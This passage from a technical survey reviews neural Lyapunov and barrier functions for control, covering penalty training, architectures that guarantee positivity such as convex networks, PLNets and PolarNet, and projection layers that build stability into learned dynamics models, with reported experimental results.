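Several robotics experiments trained certificates with penalties and then relied on sampled checks and simulation. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) trained one function to certify both convergence and safety for systems with four to nine state variables. At each training sample, the loss penalized violations of the decrease condition for several values of uncertain parameters, such as a drone's mass. In operation, the controller chose its input by solving a small quadratic program that used the learned function.

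They varied the parameters at random in simulation and compared the results with robust model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead at every instant. The table gives the share of safe runs and, for MPC, uses the better of two settings. For the planar quadrotor, a run counted as safe only if it avoided collisions and reached the goal.

| Task | State variables | Learned certificate | MPC |
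|---|---|---|---|
| Segway ducking under an obstacle | 4 | 100% | 21% |
| Satellite rendezvous | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| Drone landing with a learned ground-effect model | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Planar quadrotor among obstacles | 6 | 83% | 53% |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 9 | 100% | 100% |

So the planar quadrotor failed in 17% of runs. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controller, because the MPC used linearised models. But in the tasks with obstacles, the MPC had a safe path to follow, which the learned controller lacked.

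Plots of the learned functions showed small violations of the decrease condition on a sparse set of states. Dawson, Qin and colleagues argue that these do not matter much, citing a theorem on "almost Lyapunov" functions that allows V to rise in scattered regions if each region is small enough. Trajectories that start slightly inside a suitable sublevel set then still end up near a smaller one. But how small each region must be depends on the system, so sparseness alone isn't enough. In the example above, a single gap covering 1.1% of the range was too large. The researchers concede that good performance in simulation does not replace rigorous verification.

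Chang and Gao rely on the same theorem for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including one for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Their method penalizes actions that make the learned V rise. In the pendulum task, policies from two standard algorithms sometimes let the pendulum fall and swing all the way round before balancing it, while the policy trained with V brought it upright directly. For the quadrotor, they found a sublevel set in which the sampled violations seemed sparse enough for the theorem to apply. Two simulated walking robots also held better posture when trained with their method than with the standard algorithms. They report example trajectories and learning curves, not failure rates, and say that samples cannot certify a true Lyapunov function when the dynamics are unknown.

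*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) measures failure more directly, testing a learned barrier function for a quadrotor with 13 state variables by simulating trajectories from random states. The false-safe rate is the share of states marked safe from which the simulated quadrotor leaves the allowed set. The false-unsafe rate is the share of states marked unsafe from which it stays inside. A low false-unsafe rate can mislead, because it may only mean that the controller fails from most of the states marked unsafe. The simulations use the controller implied by the barrier function, so the rates do not directly apply to the safety filter that runs on the robot.

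### The case for penalties

Penalty training needs only a way to compute or estimate the rate of change at a state, so it works with dynamics that contain sines or learned aerodynamics, and with recorded trajectories. The computation in each training step depends on the number of samples and the size of the networks, and does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. However, good coverage requires more samples as the number of variables grows. When Dawson, Qin and colleagues moved from a car model with five variables to one with seven, the maximum tracking error rose from 0.75 to 1.03, and they suspect that larger systems need more samples for the same performance.

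When verifiers could handle only very small networks, sampled checks were often the only option. In 2022, Dawson and colleagues reported that one type of exact verifier had worked on certificate networks with 16 neurons and another on networks with up to 30. Their satellite barrier function had 512 neurons. Verifiers have improved since, but larger systems are still hard to verify.

The penalties also improve the controller, whether or not a proof follows. Most of the computation happens before deployment, and the resulting controllers can be fast. Those of Dawson, Qin and colleagues took 4 to 19 milliseconds per decision, compared with 173 to 337 for MPC. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) reports experiments in which learned certificates often held well beyond their training data.

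Penalty training mainly supplies candidates for stricter methods to check. Hu and colleagues, Ledesma Martin and Pauli, and Yarbrough and colleagues all train with penalties and then pass the result to a verifier. A candidate can also be used without a proof if it is monitored in operation. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) trains barrier functions with soft penalties, acknowledges that they may not be valid certificates, and monitors their values while the system runs.

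## Building the sign condition into the network

Whether V is positive definite depends only on V, not on the dynamics, so the network's architecture can guarantee it. The training loss then needs only a decrease term, with no positivity term to balance against it, and a verifier has one fewer condition to check.

### Adding a multiple of the norm

The simplest construction starts from any network φ with a single output. Gaby, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Lyapunov-Net*, define

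V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + a‖x‖

where a is a small positive constant. Both terms are zero at the target. Elsewhere the first is at least zero and the second is positive. The loss averages the square of max(0, ∇V · f + γ‖x‖) over the samples, which leaves one parameter, γ, to choose.

The exact value of a matters little, because a Lyapunov function multiplied by a positive constant is still a Lyapunov function. But V is at least a‖x‖, so it has a sharp tip at the target. A function such as ‖x‖² falls below a‖x‖ close to the target, however small a is, so V can match it only outside a small ball around the target. Gaby and colleagues exclude such a ball from their approximation theorem. Outside it, these networks can come arbitrarily close, in value and gradient, to any sum of α‖x‖, with α > a, and a smooth non-negative function that is zero at the target. Replacing a‖x‖ with a‖x‖² removes the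 tip.

A single output causes two problems when there are two or more state variables. Unless the gradient of φ is zero at the target, φ(x) equals φ(0) along a curve or surface through the target, where V is only a‖x‖. The sublevel sets stretch out along this curve or surface, and V has a kink across it. Gaby and colleagues also allow φ to have several outputs and the first term to be a squared length, which usually avoids both problems.

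Multiplication can also preserve positivity. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) multiplies a function already known to work near the target by exp(N(x) − N(0)), which is positive for any weights of the network N.

### Squared lengths and quadratic forms

*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) used V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the squared length of a feature vector φ(x) learned by a network. Sum-of-squares programming uses the same form, but its features are combinations of monomials that the user picks in advance.

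A squared length is never negative, but it is zero wherever all the features are zero. The network must therefore output zero only at the target, a property called a trivial null space. Richards and colleagues ensure this layer by layer, using no biases and choosing activations such as tanh that are zero only at zero. ReLU would not work because it maps every negative number to zero. Each weight matrix consists of a square block GᵀG + εI on top of an arbitrary block. The square block is positive definite for every G, so the matrix never maps a nonzero vector to zero. With this structure, no layer can be narrower than the one before it.

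They tested the construction on a simulated pendulum with a linear controller and limited torque, using three layers of 64 tanh units. The algorithm certified a sublevel set of V, simulated the pendulum from states just outside it, and retrained V to expand the set to include those that returned. After 18 updates, the set covered most of the states from which the pendulum could recover. The ellipse from a standard quadratic function did not fit the shape of that region. A sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial certified only a small set, but the comparison put this method at a disadvantage because its solver could not represent the torque limit and used a pendulum without one. Gaby and colleagues object to the restrictions on biases, widths and activations, and add that V can grow too fast away from the target.

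If the features are linear in x, V is a quadratic form xᵀPx. Every positive definite matrix P equals LLᵀ, where L, its Cholesky factor, is lower triangular with a positive diagonal. Such an L is invertible, so V = ‖Lᵀx‖² is zero only at the target. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, train a network to turn recorded trajectories into the n(n+1)/2 entries of L, where n is the number of state variables. A softplus function keeps the diagonal entries positive.

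Shen and colleagues' worked example is the system x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − 2x₂. From ten trajectories, the network produced an L with rows (0.715, 0) and (0.609, 0.0819), and a bisection search gave a decay rate of λ = 1.5 in the condition dV/dt ≤ −λV. Substituting L into the equations confirms this rate. Both eigenvalues of the system are −1, so for every rate below 2 there is a quadratic form that achieves it, although Shen and colleagues call 1.5 the maximum.

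The sublevel sets of this V are ellipses about 15 times as long as they are wide. A quadratic form allows only ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions. Letting P vary with the state, as in xᵀP(x)x from the first section, removes this limit and keeps V positive, but the gradient of V then includes the derivatives of P.

### Convex networks

An input-convex network can only represent convex functions, meaning functions whose graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Each layer computes ReLU(Az + Bx + b), where z is the previous layer's output, x is the network's input, and no entry of A is negative. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU keeps it convex because ReLU is convex and never decreases.

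The lowest point of such a network h need not be the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore use

V(x) = max(0, h(x) − h(0)) + ε‖x‖²

and *Neural Lyapunov Differentiable Predictive Control* (2022) uses a similar form with the option of a smoothed ReLU. This V is still convex, which gives it a useful shape. A convex function lies above its tangents, so V(0) ≥ V(x) − ∇V(x) · x. Since V(0) = 0, it follows that ∇V(x) · x ≥ V(x) > 0 at every state except the target. V therefore rises along every straight line out from the target and has no other local minimum.

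*Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) proves that these networks can approximate any Lipschitz convex function (one with limited slope) on a closed and bounded region. The proof approximates the function by the maximum of finitely many linear functions with offsets, and a network of this kind can compute that maximum exactly.

Convexity itself is the real restriction. All sublevel sets of a convex V are convex, so they cannot follow a region of attraction whose boundary bends inwards. Some stable systems have no convex Lyapunov function over the whole space. One is the system from the first section that has no polynomial Lyapunov function:

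x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂
x₂′ = −x₂

Suppose a convex V falls along every trajectory, and take a sublevel set that contains the points (1, 1) and (0, 9). Because the set is convex, whenever it contains a point (X, 1), it also contains the midpoint between that point and (0, 9), which is (X/2, 5). The trajectory from there reaches x₂ = 1 at x₁ = (X/2)e⁴/5, or about 5.5X. Since V falls along the trajectory, the set contains (5.5X, 1) too. Repeating the argument shows that the set contains points arbitrarily far out. This is a contradiction, because a convex function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere grows at least linearly along every ray.

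*Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2020) uses a convex V to correct learned dynamics so that V falls. It notes that convexity may be too strict and offers the option of replacing g(x), where g is convex, with g(F(x)), where F is an invertible network. F can bend the sublevel sets but cannot split them into pieces, so no new local minimum appears. The Lyapunov function given earlier, log(1 + x₁²) + x₂², has this form. Here g is the squared length, and F replaces x₁ with √log(1 + x₁²), keeping the sign of x₁.

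*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* composes layers that increase along every ray from the target. The network's sublevel sets need not be convex, but they must be star-shaped, meaning that they contain the straight segment from the target to each of their points. This allows log(1 + x₁²) + x₂² but rules out any function with a sublevel set that curls around the target like a hook.

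### Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks

Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, built a network with upper and lower limits on how much it can stretch distances. For any two inputs x and y, its output G satisfies

μ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ ν‖x − y‖

with 0 < μ ≤ ν. G has as many outputs as inputs. The function V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖² is then a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet. Setting y = 0 gives

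(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖²

so V is positive definite, with a quadratic limit on each side. The lower limit on stretching also gives ‖∇V‖² ≥ 2μ²V, which is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The gradient is therefore nonzero everywhere except at the target, although V need not be convex.

Wang and colleagues obtain these limits by alternating two types of layer. One type rotates or reflects its input, which preserves distances. The other computes μx + H(x), where the weights of the network H satisfy a matrix inequality that guarantees the limits for that layer. The limits for the whole network are the products of the layers' limits. A formula turns unrestricted parameters into weights that satisfy the inequality, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network. The network has about 1.5 times as many parameters as an earlier design based on spectral normalization, which limits each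 layer separately, but its guaranteed limits are much tighter.

Wang and colleagues call the ratio ν/μ the distortion, and a larger ratio makes the network more flexible. The ratio also limits the systems for which the network can be a Lyapunov function. Since V falls along a trajectory, (μ²/2)‖x(t)‖² ≤ V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x(0)‖², so the trajectory never gets more than ν/μ times as far from the target as it started. The system above has a trajectory from (10, 10) that gets more than 570 times as far away, and the factor grows without limit for more distant starts. Therefore, no PLNet can be a Lyapunov function for this system over the whole plane.

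### Positive but flat

None of these constructions guarantees that V falls. The shape of a positive definite V can even make that impossible in continuous time. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PolarNet*, give the example

V(x) = x² + sin²(πx)

for a single state variable. This V is the squared length of the feature vector (x, sin πx), which is zero only at x = 0, so V is positive definite. Its slope, 2x + π sin(2πx), is zero at the target but also at x ≈ 0.558, where V has a local maximum, and at x ≈ 0.903, where it has a local minimum. The same happens at the mirror-image points on the negative side. Because dV/dt is the slope times x′, it is zero at all these points no matter what the controller does.

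Training can stall at such a V. Suppose the controller always moves the state downhill on V, so that x′ = −(2x + π sin(2πx)). Then dV/dt is minus the square of V's slope, so it is never positive. The hinge loss is therefore zero at every sample and provides no gradient for further training. But from every starting state above 0.558, the system settles at 0.903 instead of the target.

A margin helps only if a sample falls close enough to a flat point. With a required decrease of 0.01, a sample near the false resting point produces a positive loss only if it is within about 0.0055 of that point. Counterexample search and extra sampling around the current region of attraction also help, but Zhong and colleagues argue that none of these remedies removes the cause.

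Lyapunov-Net and the network of Richards and colleagues both allow extra flat points. In Richards and colleagues' network, the features never return to zero, but when layers are wider than the state, the feature vector can lengthen and then shorten as the state moves outwards. Convex networks and PLNets rule out extra flat points.

In discrete time, the decrease condition contains no gradient, so extra flat points can be harmless because a step can jump past a hump in V. For example, if x_next = 0.3x, the same V falls at every state except the target. At the flat point x = 0.903, it drops from 0.905 to about 0.64. With smaller steps, the condition can fail. If x_next = 0.9x, V rises from 0.905 to 0.97 at that point.

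### PolarNet

Zhong and colleagues remove the extra flat points with V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is an invertible network with as many outputs as inputs and Ψ(0) = 0. Each layer of Ψ splits its input into two parts, y and z. It passes y on unchanged and replaces z with

z · exp(s(y)) + t(y)

where s and t are ordinary networks and the multiplication is entry by entry. To undo the layer, one subtracts t(y) and divides by exp(s(y)), which is never zero. The next layer swaps the two parts. The networks for t have no biases and use tanh, so t(0) = 0 and every layer sends zero to zero.

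By the chain rule, ∇V = 2JᵀΨ(x), where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of Ψ. Ψ(x) is zero only at the target, so if J is invertible everywhere, the gradient is nonzero everywhere except at the target. Zhong and colleagues state the result for every smooth invertible Ψ, which is slightly too general. In one dimension, Ψ(x) = (x − 1)³ + 1 is smooth and invertible with Ψ(0) = 0, but the derivative of Ψ² is also zero at x = 1. Their network avoids this problem because its exponential factors keep J invertible.

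A second theorem shows that any smooth, positive definite V equals ‖Ψ‖² for some smooth invertible Ψ, provided that V has bounded sublevel sets, no flat point except the target, and an invertible matrix of second derivatives there. The proof follows the gradient of V to match each of its level sets with a sphere. Zhong and colleagues combine this theorem with a known result that layers of this type can approximate any such Ψ, and with a converse theorem that every asymptotically stable target has a Lyapunov function without extra flat points. They conclude that PolarNet can accurately model a Lyapunov function for any asymptotically stable target when the dynamics are locally Lipschitz.

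However, the decrease condition depends on the gradient of V, so closely matching V's values is not enough to guarantee it. PolarNet is also real-analytic, so, like a plain tanh network, it cannot satisfy the conditions all the way to the target for the cubic system of Liu and Fitzsimmons.

Convex networks with an added ε‖x‖² have a single flat point, and so do PLNets, although Zhong and colleagues also believe that PolarNet is the first architecture to enforce this property for learned Lyapunov functions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that PLNets were already in use as Lyapunov functions in 2024. PolarNet adds smoothness without requiring either convexity or fixed quadratic limits.

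In their first experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained four architectures to copy given functions of two variables. When a function had extra minima, a plain network, Lyapunov-Net and another positive definite architecture all reproduced them. PolarNet never produced extra minima, so it fitted those functions badly, as intended.

Zhong and colleagues designed the second experiment to produce the failure. The system has two state variables and two inputs, and at zero velocity the effect of the first input reverses about 0.59 from the target. A linear controller that is designed at the target and relies on that input therefore pushes the wrong way beyond that point. With an existing training method and its original network, V developed several minima, and some simulated trajectories went to the wrong one. After they replaced only the network for V with PolarNet, training produced a controller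 that brought the simulated trajectories to the target. A second training method gave similar results on a related system. The experiments show that the failure can happen and that PolarNet can avoid it, but not how often it happens on ordinary control tasks. Zhong and colleagues also report no success rates over repeated runs and no formal proof for the resulting controllers.

### A comparison on two control tasks

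In November 2026, Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several architectures by the size of the region of attraction that a verifier could certify. They worked in discrete time, where a V with extra flat points could still be a valid certificate. The two tasks, balancing a pendulum and steering a vehicle along a circular path, each have two state variables. The neural forms of V had between 321 and 342 parameters, and they trained each form five times, for up to 15 minutes per run.

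The plain network used V = g(x) − g(0), which is zero at the target but not necessarily positive elsewhere. A positive version used V = max(0, g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. The convex networks added either ε‖x‖₁ or ε‖x‖². The PLNet had μ = 0.5 and ν = 2. The baseline used a quadratic form for V and trained only the controller.

The verifier first had to certify the whole training box, which ran from −12 to 12 in each variable for the pendulum and from −3 to 3 for the vehicle. It then checked successive rings outside the box, without retraining, until a ring failed. The table gives the average certified area before and after this expansion, and the average total time in seconds for training and verification.

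| Form of V | Pendulum: area | Expanded | Time | Path: area | Expanded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 259 | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 |
| Quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 159 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 |
| Convex, ε‖x‖₁ | 50.4 | 256.0 | 239 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 107 |
| Convex, ε‖x‖² | 33.6 | 211.5 | 359 | 9.3 | 16.2 | 156 |
| Plain network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 243 | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 |
| Plain, made positive | 24.5 | 112.5 | 274 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 141 |

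The PLNet certified the largest area within the training box on both tasks, but for the vehicle its lead over the quadratic form was only 13%. After expansion, the PLNet was far ahead on the pendulum, but for the vehicle the quadratic form certified 2.3 times as much area as the PLNet. The quadratic form also beat all the other neural forms in every area column and took the least time. It might have done better if it had been trained along with the controller.

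Making the plain network positive by construction did not help by itself. The positive version had a smaller certified area on average than the original on both tasks, and it needed more rounds of training and verification. With only five runs and widely varying areas, part of the gap in area may be chance.

Shape seems to have mattered more. In a separate test, Ledesma Martin and Pauli kept μ at 0.5 and varied ν from 1 to 16, with one run for each value. As ν rose, the area before expansion fell steadily from 262 to 64 on the pendulum. The decline on the vehicle was smaller and less regular, from 15.3 to 10.4. A small ratio of ν to μ forces the sublevel sets to be nearly round, and a round set can cover much of a square box before it reaches the edge. The least flexible network they tried therefore gave the best results. This advantage depends partly on the choice of units, because a set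 that is round in radians and radians per second would be elongated in other units. They also warn that limits that are too tight can make training and verification fail.

Quadratic outputs can make verification harder. With ReLU units and ‖x‖₁, V is piecewise linear, and the verifier solves a mixed-integer linear program. With a squared term, it must solve a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is generally non-convex and slower to solve. On the pendulum, one of the five runs of the convex network with ε‖x‖² failed to certify the box in time, while every run of the other forms succeeded. The four successful runs with ε‖x‖² took about 36 seconds per round of training and verification, compared with about 17 for the version with ε‖x‖₁.

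The PLNet took 57 seconds per round on the pendulum, but much of that was probably training, because an earlier training phase of the same length took 36 seconds without verification. The PLNet also passed in its first round in every run, while the convex and plain networks averaged more than five rounds. During the expansion, which involves verification but no training, all six forms took about 8 seconds for each unit added to the half-width of the pendulum's box. The extra time needed for a quadratic output therefore varied considerably between stages.

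### State spaces with rotations

All these constructions treat the state as a list of ordinary numbers, which does not quite suit angles. The pendulum's box above extends to 12 radians, almost two full turns in each direction. A pendulum at 2π radians is upright, but V is positive there and must decrease, so the controller has to rotate the pendulum a full turn back to 0.

Treating the angle as a point on a circle causes a different problem. If the state is just an angle, a smooth V has a highest point on the circle, where its slope is zero. In continuous time, V therefore cannot decrease at that point under any controller, whatever the network architecture.

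Akhtar and Barreau (2026), in *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)*, adapt Lyapunov-Net to rotations. The state consists of a rotation matrix R and a vector x of angular velocities, and the target is no rotation and no velocity. They use

V(R, x) = ‖ψ(log R, x) − ψ(0, 0)‖² + α(‖R − I‖² + ‖x‖²)

where ψ is a network, I is the identity matrix and α is positive. The matrix logarithm turns R into a short list of numbers, which for a rotation in the plane is just the angle. V is positive definite for the same reason as in Lyapunov-Net.

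The logarithm is not unique for a rotation by half a turn, so Akhtar and Barreau leave out rotations that contain a half-turn. This can exclude states from which the system would converge, such as that of a pendulum swinging through the bottom fast enough to reach the top. They prove that if the system has a quadratic Lyapunov function near the target, V can approximate every twice continuously differentiable Lyapunov function and its gradient on any closed and bounded set that avoids half-turns.

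The method was tested on a rotation in the plane with one angular velocity. The learned sublevel set covered 64.3% of the true region of attraction. Training failed when ψ was removed, leaving only the quadratic term. The decrease condition was checked only at sampled states, so the set is an estimate and not a certified region.

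## Building the decrease condition into a learned model

Whether V decreases depends on the dynamics as well as on V, so an architecture for V alone cannot guarantee the decrease condition. If the dynamics are fixed, training has to find a V that decreases under them. But when engineers have only measurements of a system, they often train a network to model the dynamics too, and they can change its output so that V decreases. Manek and Kolter do this in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* to build models that are stable by construction.

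### Projecting onto a half-space

One network outputs a candidate velocity p(x) at each state, and a second network outputs V. The final model f must satisfy ∇V · f ≤ −αV for a chosen positive α. At each state, V and ∇V are fixed, so the condition is a linear inequality in the velocity. The velocities that satisfy it form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to ∇V.

If the proposal lies in the half-space, the model uses it unchanged. Otherwise the model uses the nearest velocity that does. Let r = ∇V · p + αV be the size of the violation. A correction d must lower the product with ∇V by at least r, so ∇V · d ≤ −r. A vector of length ‖d‖ can lower that product by at most ‖∇V‖‖d‖, so d must have length at least r/‖∇V‖. The only correction that short points straight down the gradient: d = −r∇V/‖∇V‖². One formula covers both cases:

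f = p − [max(0, ∇V · p + αV) / ‖∇V‖²] ∇V

Suppose V = ½‖x‖², the state is x = (1, 1), the proposal is p = (1, −0.5) and α = 0.5. Then V = 1 and ∇V = (1, 1), so the proposal would make V rise at a rate of 0.5, while the condition requires V to fall at a rate of at least 0.5. The violation is 1 and ‖∇V‖² = 2, so the correction is −½(1, 1). The corrected velocity is (0.5, −1), and V changes at a rate of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which just meets the condition.

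Gradient descent can train both networks through this formula by fitting f to measured velocities. Even a model with random weights satisfies the decrease condition, so the loss doesn't need a stability term, which penalty training has to balance against the other loss terms.

### The one condition left to check

The formula divides by ‖∇V‖², so it is undefined wherever the gradient of V is zero. No velocity can make V decrease at such a point, so the gradient must be nonzero everywhere except at the target. Convex networks, PLNets and PolarNet ensure this through their architecture.

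Manek and Kolter build V from a convex network plus ε‖x‖², with a smoothed ReLU so that ∇V is continuous. They prove that every trajectory of the model converges exponentially to the target. Their theorem also covers the version with the invertible network F, but the proof relies on a lower bound on ‖∇V‖ that comes from convexity. When F bends the sublevel sets enough, the gradient of ε‖x‖² can cancel the gradient of the rest of V, so that ∇V is zero at a point away from the target.

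Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) explain in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* that building in the decrease condition makes the certificate easier to check, because it only remains to check that ∇V is nonzero away from the target. That condition involves only V, whereas the usual check involves both V and the dynamics.

The formula becomes 0/0 at the target. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, warn that the factor ∇V/‖∇V‖² grows without limit near the target and can make the model's velocity change too abruptly for its equations to have well-defined solutions. This happens if the proposal is not zero at the target. If the proposal is zero there and V is nearly quadratic, the violation shrinks with the square of the distance to the target, so the correction still shrinks to zero.

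### Pendulums and video

Manek and Kolter trained models of damped pendulums with up to eight links, using pairs of states and velocities from a simulator. For the eight-link pendulum, which has 16 state variables, the prediction errors of their model and an ordinary network both grew at first. The ordinary network's error kept growing, while their model's error later shrank because the model and the true pendulum settle at the same resting position.

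Part of this advantage comes from the choice of task, which favors a model with the end point of the motion built in. The constraint also makes the fit worse at the upright position, where an exactly balanced pendulum does not move but a model whose target is the hanging position must predict a speed of at least αV/‖∇V‖.

They also applied the method to video. One network compressed each frame to 320 numbers, and a stable model predicted how these numbers change. With an unconstrained model, the numbers soon diverged and the picture froze. The stable model kept producing realistic frames over long runs. However, any model that converges to a single point must eventually settle on a single image.

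### Discrete time

In discrete time, the model proposes a next state y, and the next state must satisfy V(next state) ≤ βV(x) for some β between 0 and 1. The acceptable next states no longer form a half-space, so *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) shrinks the proposal towards the target by a factor γ. If V is convex, γ = βV(x)/V(y) meets this requirement, because convexity and V(0) = 0 give V(γy) ≤ γV(y) = βV(x).

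This factor often shrinks the proposal more than necessary. For example, with V = ‖x‖², x = (1, 0), β = 0.9 and the proposal (1, 1), the factor is 0.45, which lowers V to about 0.41, although the condition allows 0.9. If V increases along every ray from the target, a numerical search finds the factor that makes the new value of V exactly βV(x), even if V is not convex. In the example, this factor is about 0.67.

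The search stops within some tolerance δ. Lawrence and colleagues show that the model remains stable if δ is at most (1 − β)V(x), although it may no longer converge exponentially. This limit shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target, so a fixed tolerance eventually exceeds it. With β = 0.9 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee no longer holds once V falls below 10⁻⁵.

In a test on a nonlinear system with two state variables, the models with a convex V strayed further from the true trajectories than the model with a non-convex V. Lawrence and colleagues also extend the method to random systems by making the predicted mean satisfy the decrease condition and scaling the predicted noise so that it goes to zero as V does. The extension therefore excludes systems that noise still disturbs at the target. *LILAD* (2025) uses a similar shrinking factor for models that adapt to new data, and proves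 that a suitable factor between 0 and 1 always exists.

### Learning a controller with the model

If the projection were applied separately for every control input, the model would be stable whatever the controller does, which is wrong for most machines. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, therefore train a controller π along with the model and V. At each state, they compute the correction for the input u = π(x) and apply it for all inputs. The model is then stable under π but can be unstable under other controllers.

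The loss measures only how well the model predicts velocities, with extra weight on samples whose input is close to π(x). It does not reward fast or efficient control. The controller is trained only because the correction and the sample weights depend on it.

Min and colleagues use an ordinary network inside V, so V can have flat points, where its gradient is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, they replace ‖∇V‖² in the denominator with 0.001 wherever it is smaller. There the correction removes only the fraction ‖∇V‖²/0.001 of the violation, so V may still rise. This always affects some states near the target. Their V includes ½‖x‖², and where the network's contribution is zero, ∇V = x, so the correction is too weak within about 0.03 of the target. Bae and colleagues use the same safeguard but add a penalty on small gradients. They guarantee the decrease only where the gradient is large enough,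 outside a neighborhood of the target.

The experiments used 100,000 samples for each of three systems, an oscillator, an inverted pendulum and a bicycle following a circular path. In simulation, the controllers stabilized both the learned models and the true systems. The plots compare trajectories from five random starting states per system. For the pendulum, the true and predicted trajectories approached the target at noticeably different speeds, which the researchers attribute to model errors at low angular velocity.

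### Models that are stable only locally

Many systems converge only from a bounded region of attraction. A globally stable model of such a system must be wrong outside that region, because it sends every trajectory to the target. True trajectories that start on the region's boundary stay on it, so the model can also be wrong there. If V is constant along the boundary, the true dV/dt is zero there, but the projection forces the model's dV/dt to −αV or lower. The model's velocity is then off by at least αV/‖∇V‖.

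In June 2026, Harting and colleagues proposed a different layer to avoid this. It keeps the part of the proposed velocity that is perpendicular to ∇V and always replaces the part along ∇V, so that

dV/dt = −‖∇V‖ ω(x)(1 − V²)

where ω is a third network that is positive away from the target. V falls where V < 1, stays constant where V = 1 and rises where V > 1. The model's region of attraction is therefore exactly the set V < 1. Most other methods prove only an inner estimate.

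They also prove that such models can approximate any sufficiently smooth, exponentially stable dynamics on closed and bounded sets inside the region of attraction. The theorem assumes that the networks for V and ω can approximate every function with the required properties. It is an open question whether the architectures they use, including a PLNet for V, can do so.

The tests covered two versions of a Van der Pol oscillator and a model of two connected power generators, all with two state variables. The learned region classified 96.5% to 98.8% of the sampled starting states correctly, compared with 64.8% to 93.3% for a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial. But every state inside the polynomial's region converged, while for the power system 3.3% of the states inside the learned region did not. The set V < 1 is exactly the region of attraction of the learned model, but only an estimate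 of the true system's region.

On the milder oscillator, the local model's predicted trajectories had an average relative error of 0.018, compared with 0.603 for Manek and Kolter's globally stable model. On the stiffer oscillator, the median errors were 0.078 and 0.653, but the averages were close, at 0.524 and 0.571, because the local model predicted some trajectories very badly. On the power system, the global model did better, with an average error of 0.075 compared with 0.162. A small change to that system's dynamics makes it globally stable, so forcing global stability reduces accuracy only slightly there.

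### HardNet and its approximation theorem

Forcing a network to obey a constraint could also make it unable to represent the functions of interest. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, address this for a general layer that enforces several linear constraints at once. The constraints have the form l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ u(x), where y is the output and A, l and u may depend on the input x. The layer computes

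y + A⁺[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying this result by A gives Ay with each entry clipped to its limits, so every constraint holds. When A is the single row ∇Vᵀ and the upper limit is −αV, the layer is Manek and Kolter's projection. When A has several rows, the result satisfies the constraints but is not always the nearest point to y that does.

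The theorem guarantees that if a class of networks can approximate a set of target functions arbitrarily closely, the same networks with this layer can approximate every function in the set that satisfies the constraints. The proof bounds the error after correction in terms of the error before it. The theorem requires a closed and bounded set of inputs, a continuous A with linearly independent rows at every input, and constraints that some output can satisfy.

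Harting and colleagues point out that the theorem does not settle the question for learned stable models. The row ∇Vᵀ is zero at the target, which violates the independence requirement. The theorem also takes V as given, and a poor choice of V excludes the true dynamics. For example, the system in the first section that has no polynomial Lyapunov function also has no convex V that works over the whole plane.

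Safety and stability constraints can contradict each other. Suppose a barrier function has to keep the state out of a bounded obstacle that does not contain the target. At the point on the obstacle's surface where V is highest, ∇V points straight out of the obstacle. V can then fall, as the Lyapunov condition requires, only if the state moves into the obstacle, which the barrier condition forbids. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) combines a stability and a safety inequality in a learned motion model by making the smallest change to the last layer's weights that satisfies both. Its safety function is a network fitted to simulated trajectories, so the safety guarantee also depends on that fit.

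Min and Azizan trained networks to learn a function on the interval from −2 to 2, using 50 samples between −1.2 and 1.2. The function's forbidden regions were known across the whole interval. The mean squared error was 0.16 with the layer, 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for a network with penalties. The layer helped because it applied the constraints where there were no samples. They also trained networks to solve optimization problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. The network with the layer satisfied all the constraints and came within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's objective value. It took 7 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the solver. The network with penalties violated all 50 equality constraints, though by small amounts.

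### Hard projection and soft penalties under distribution shift

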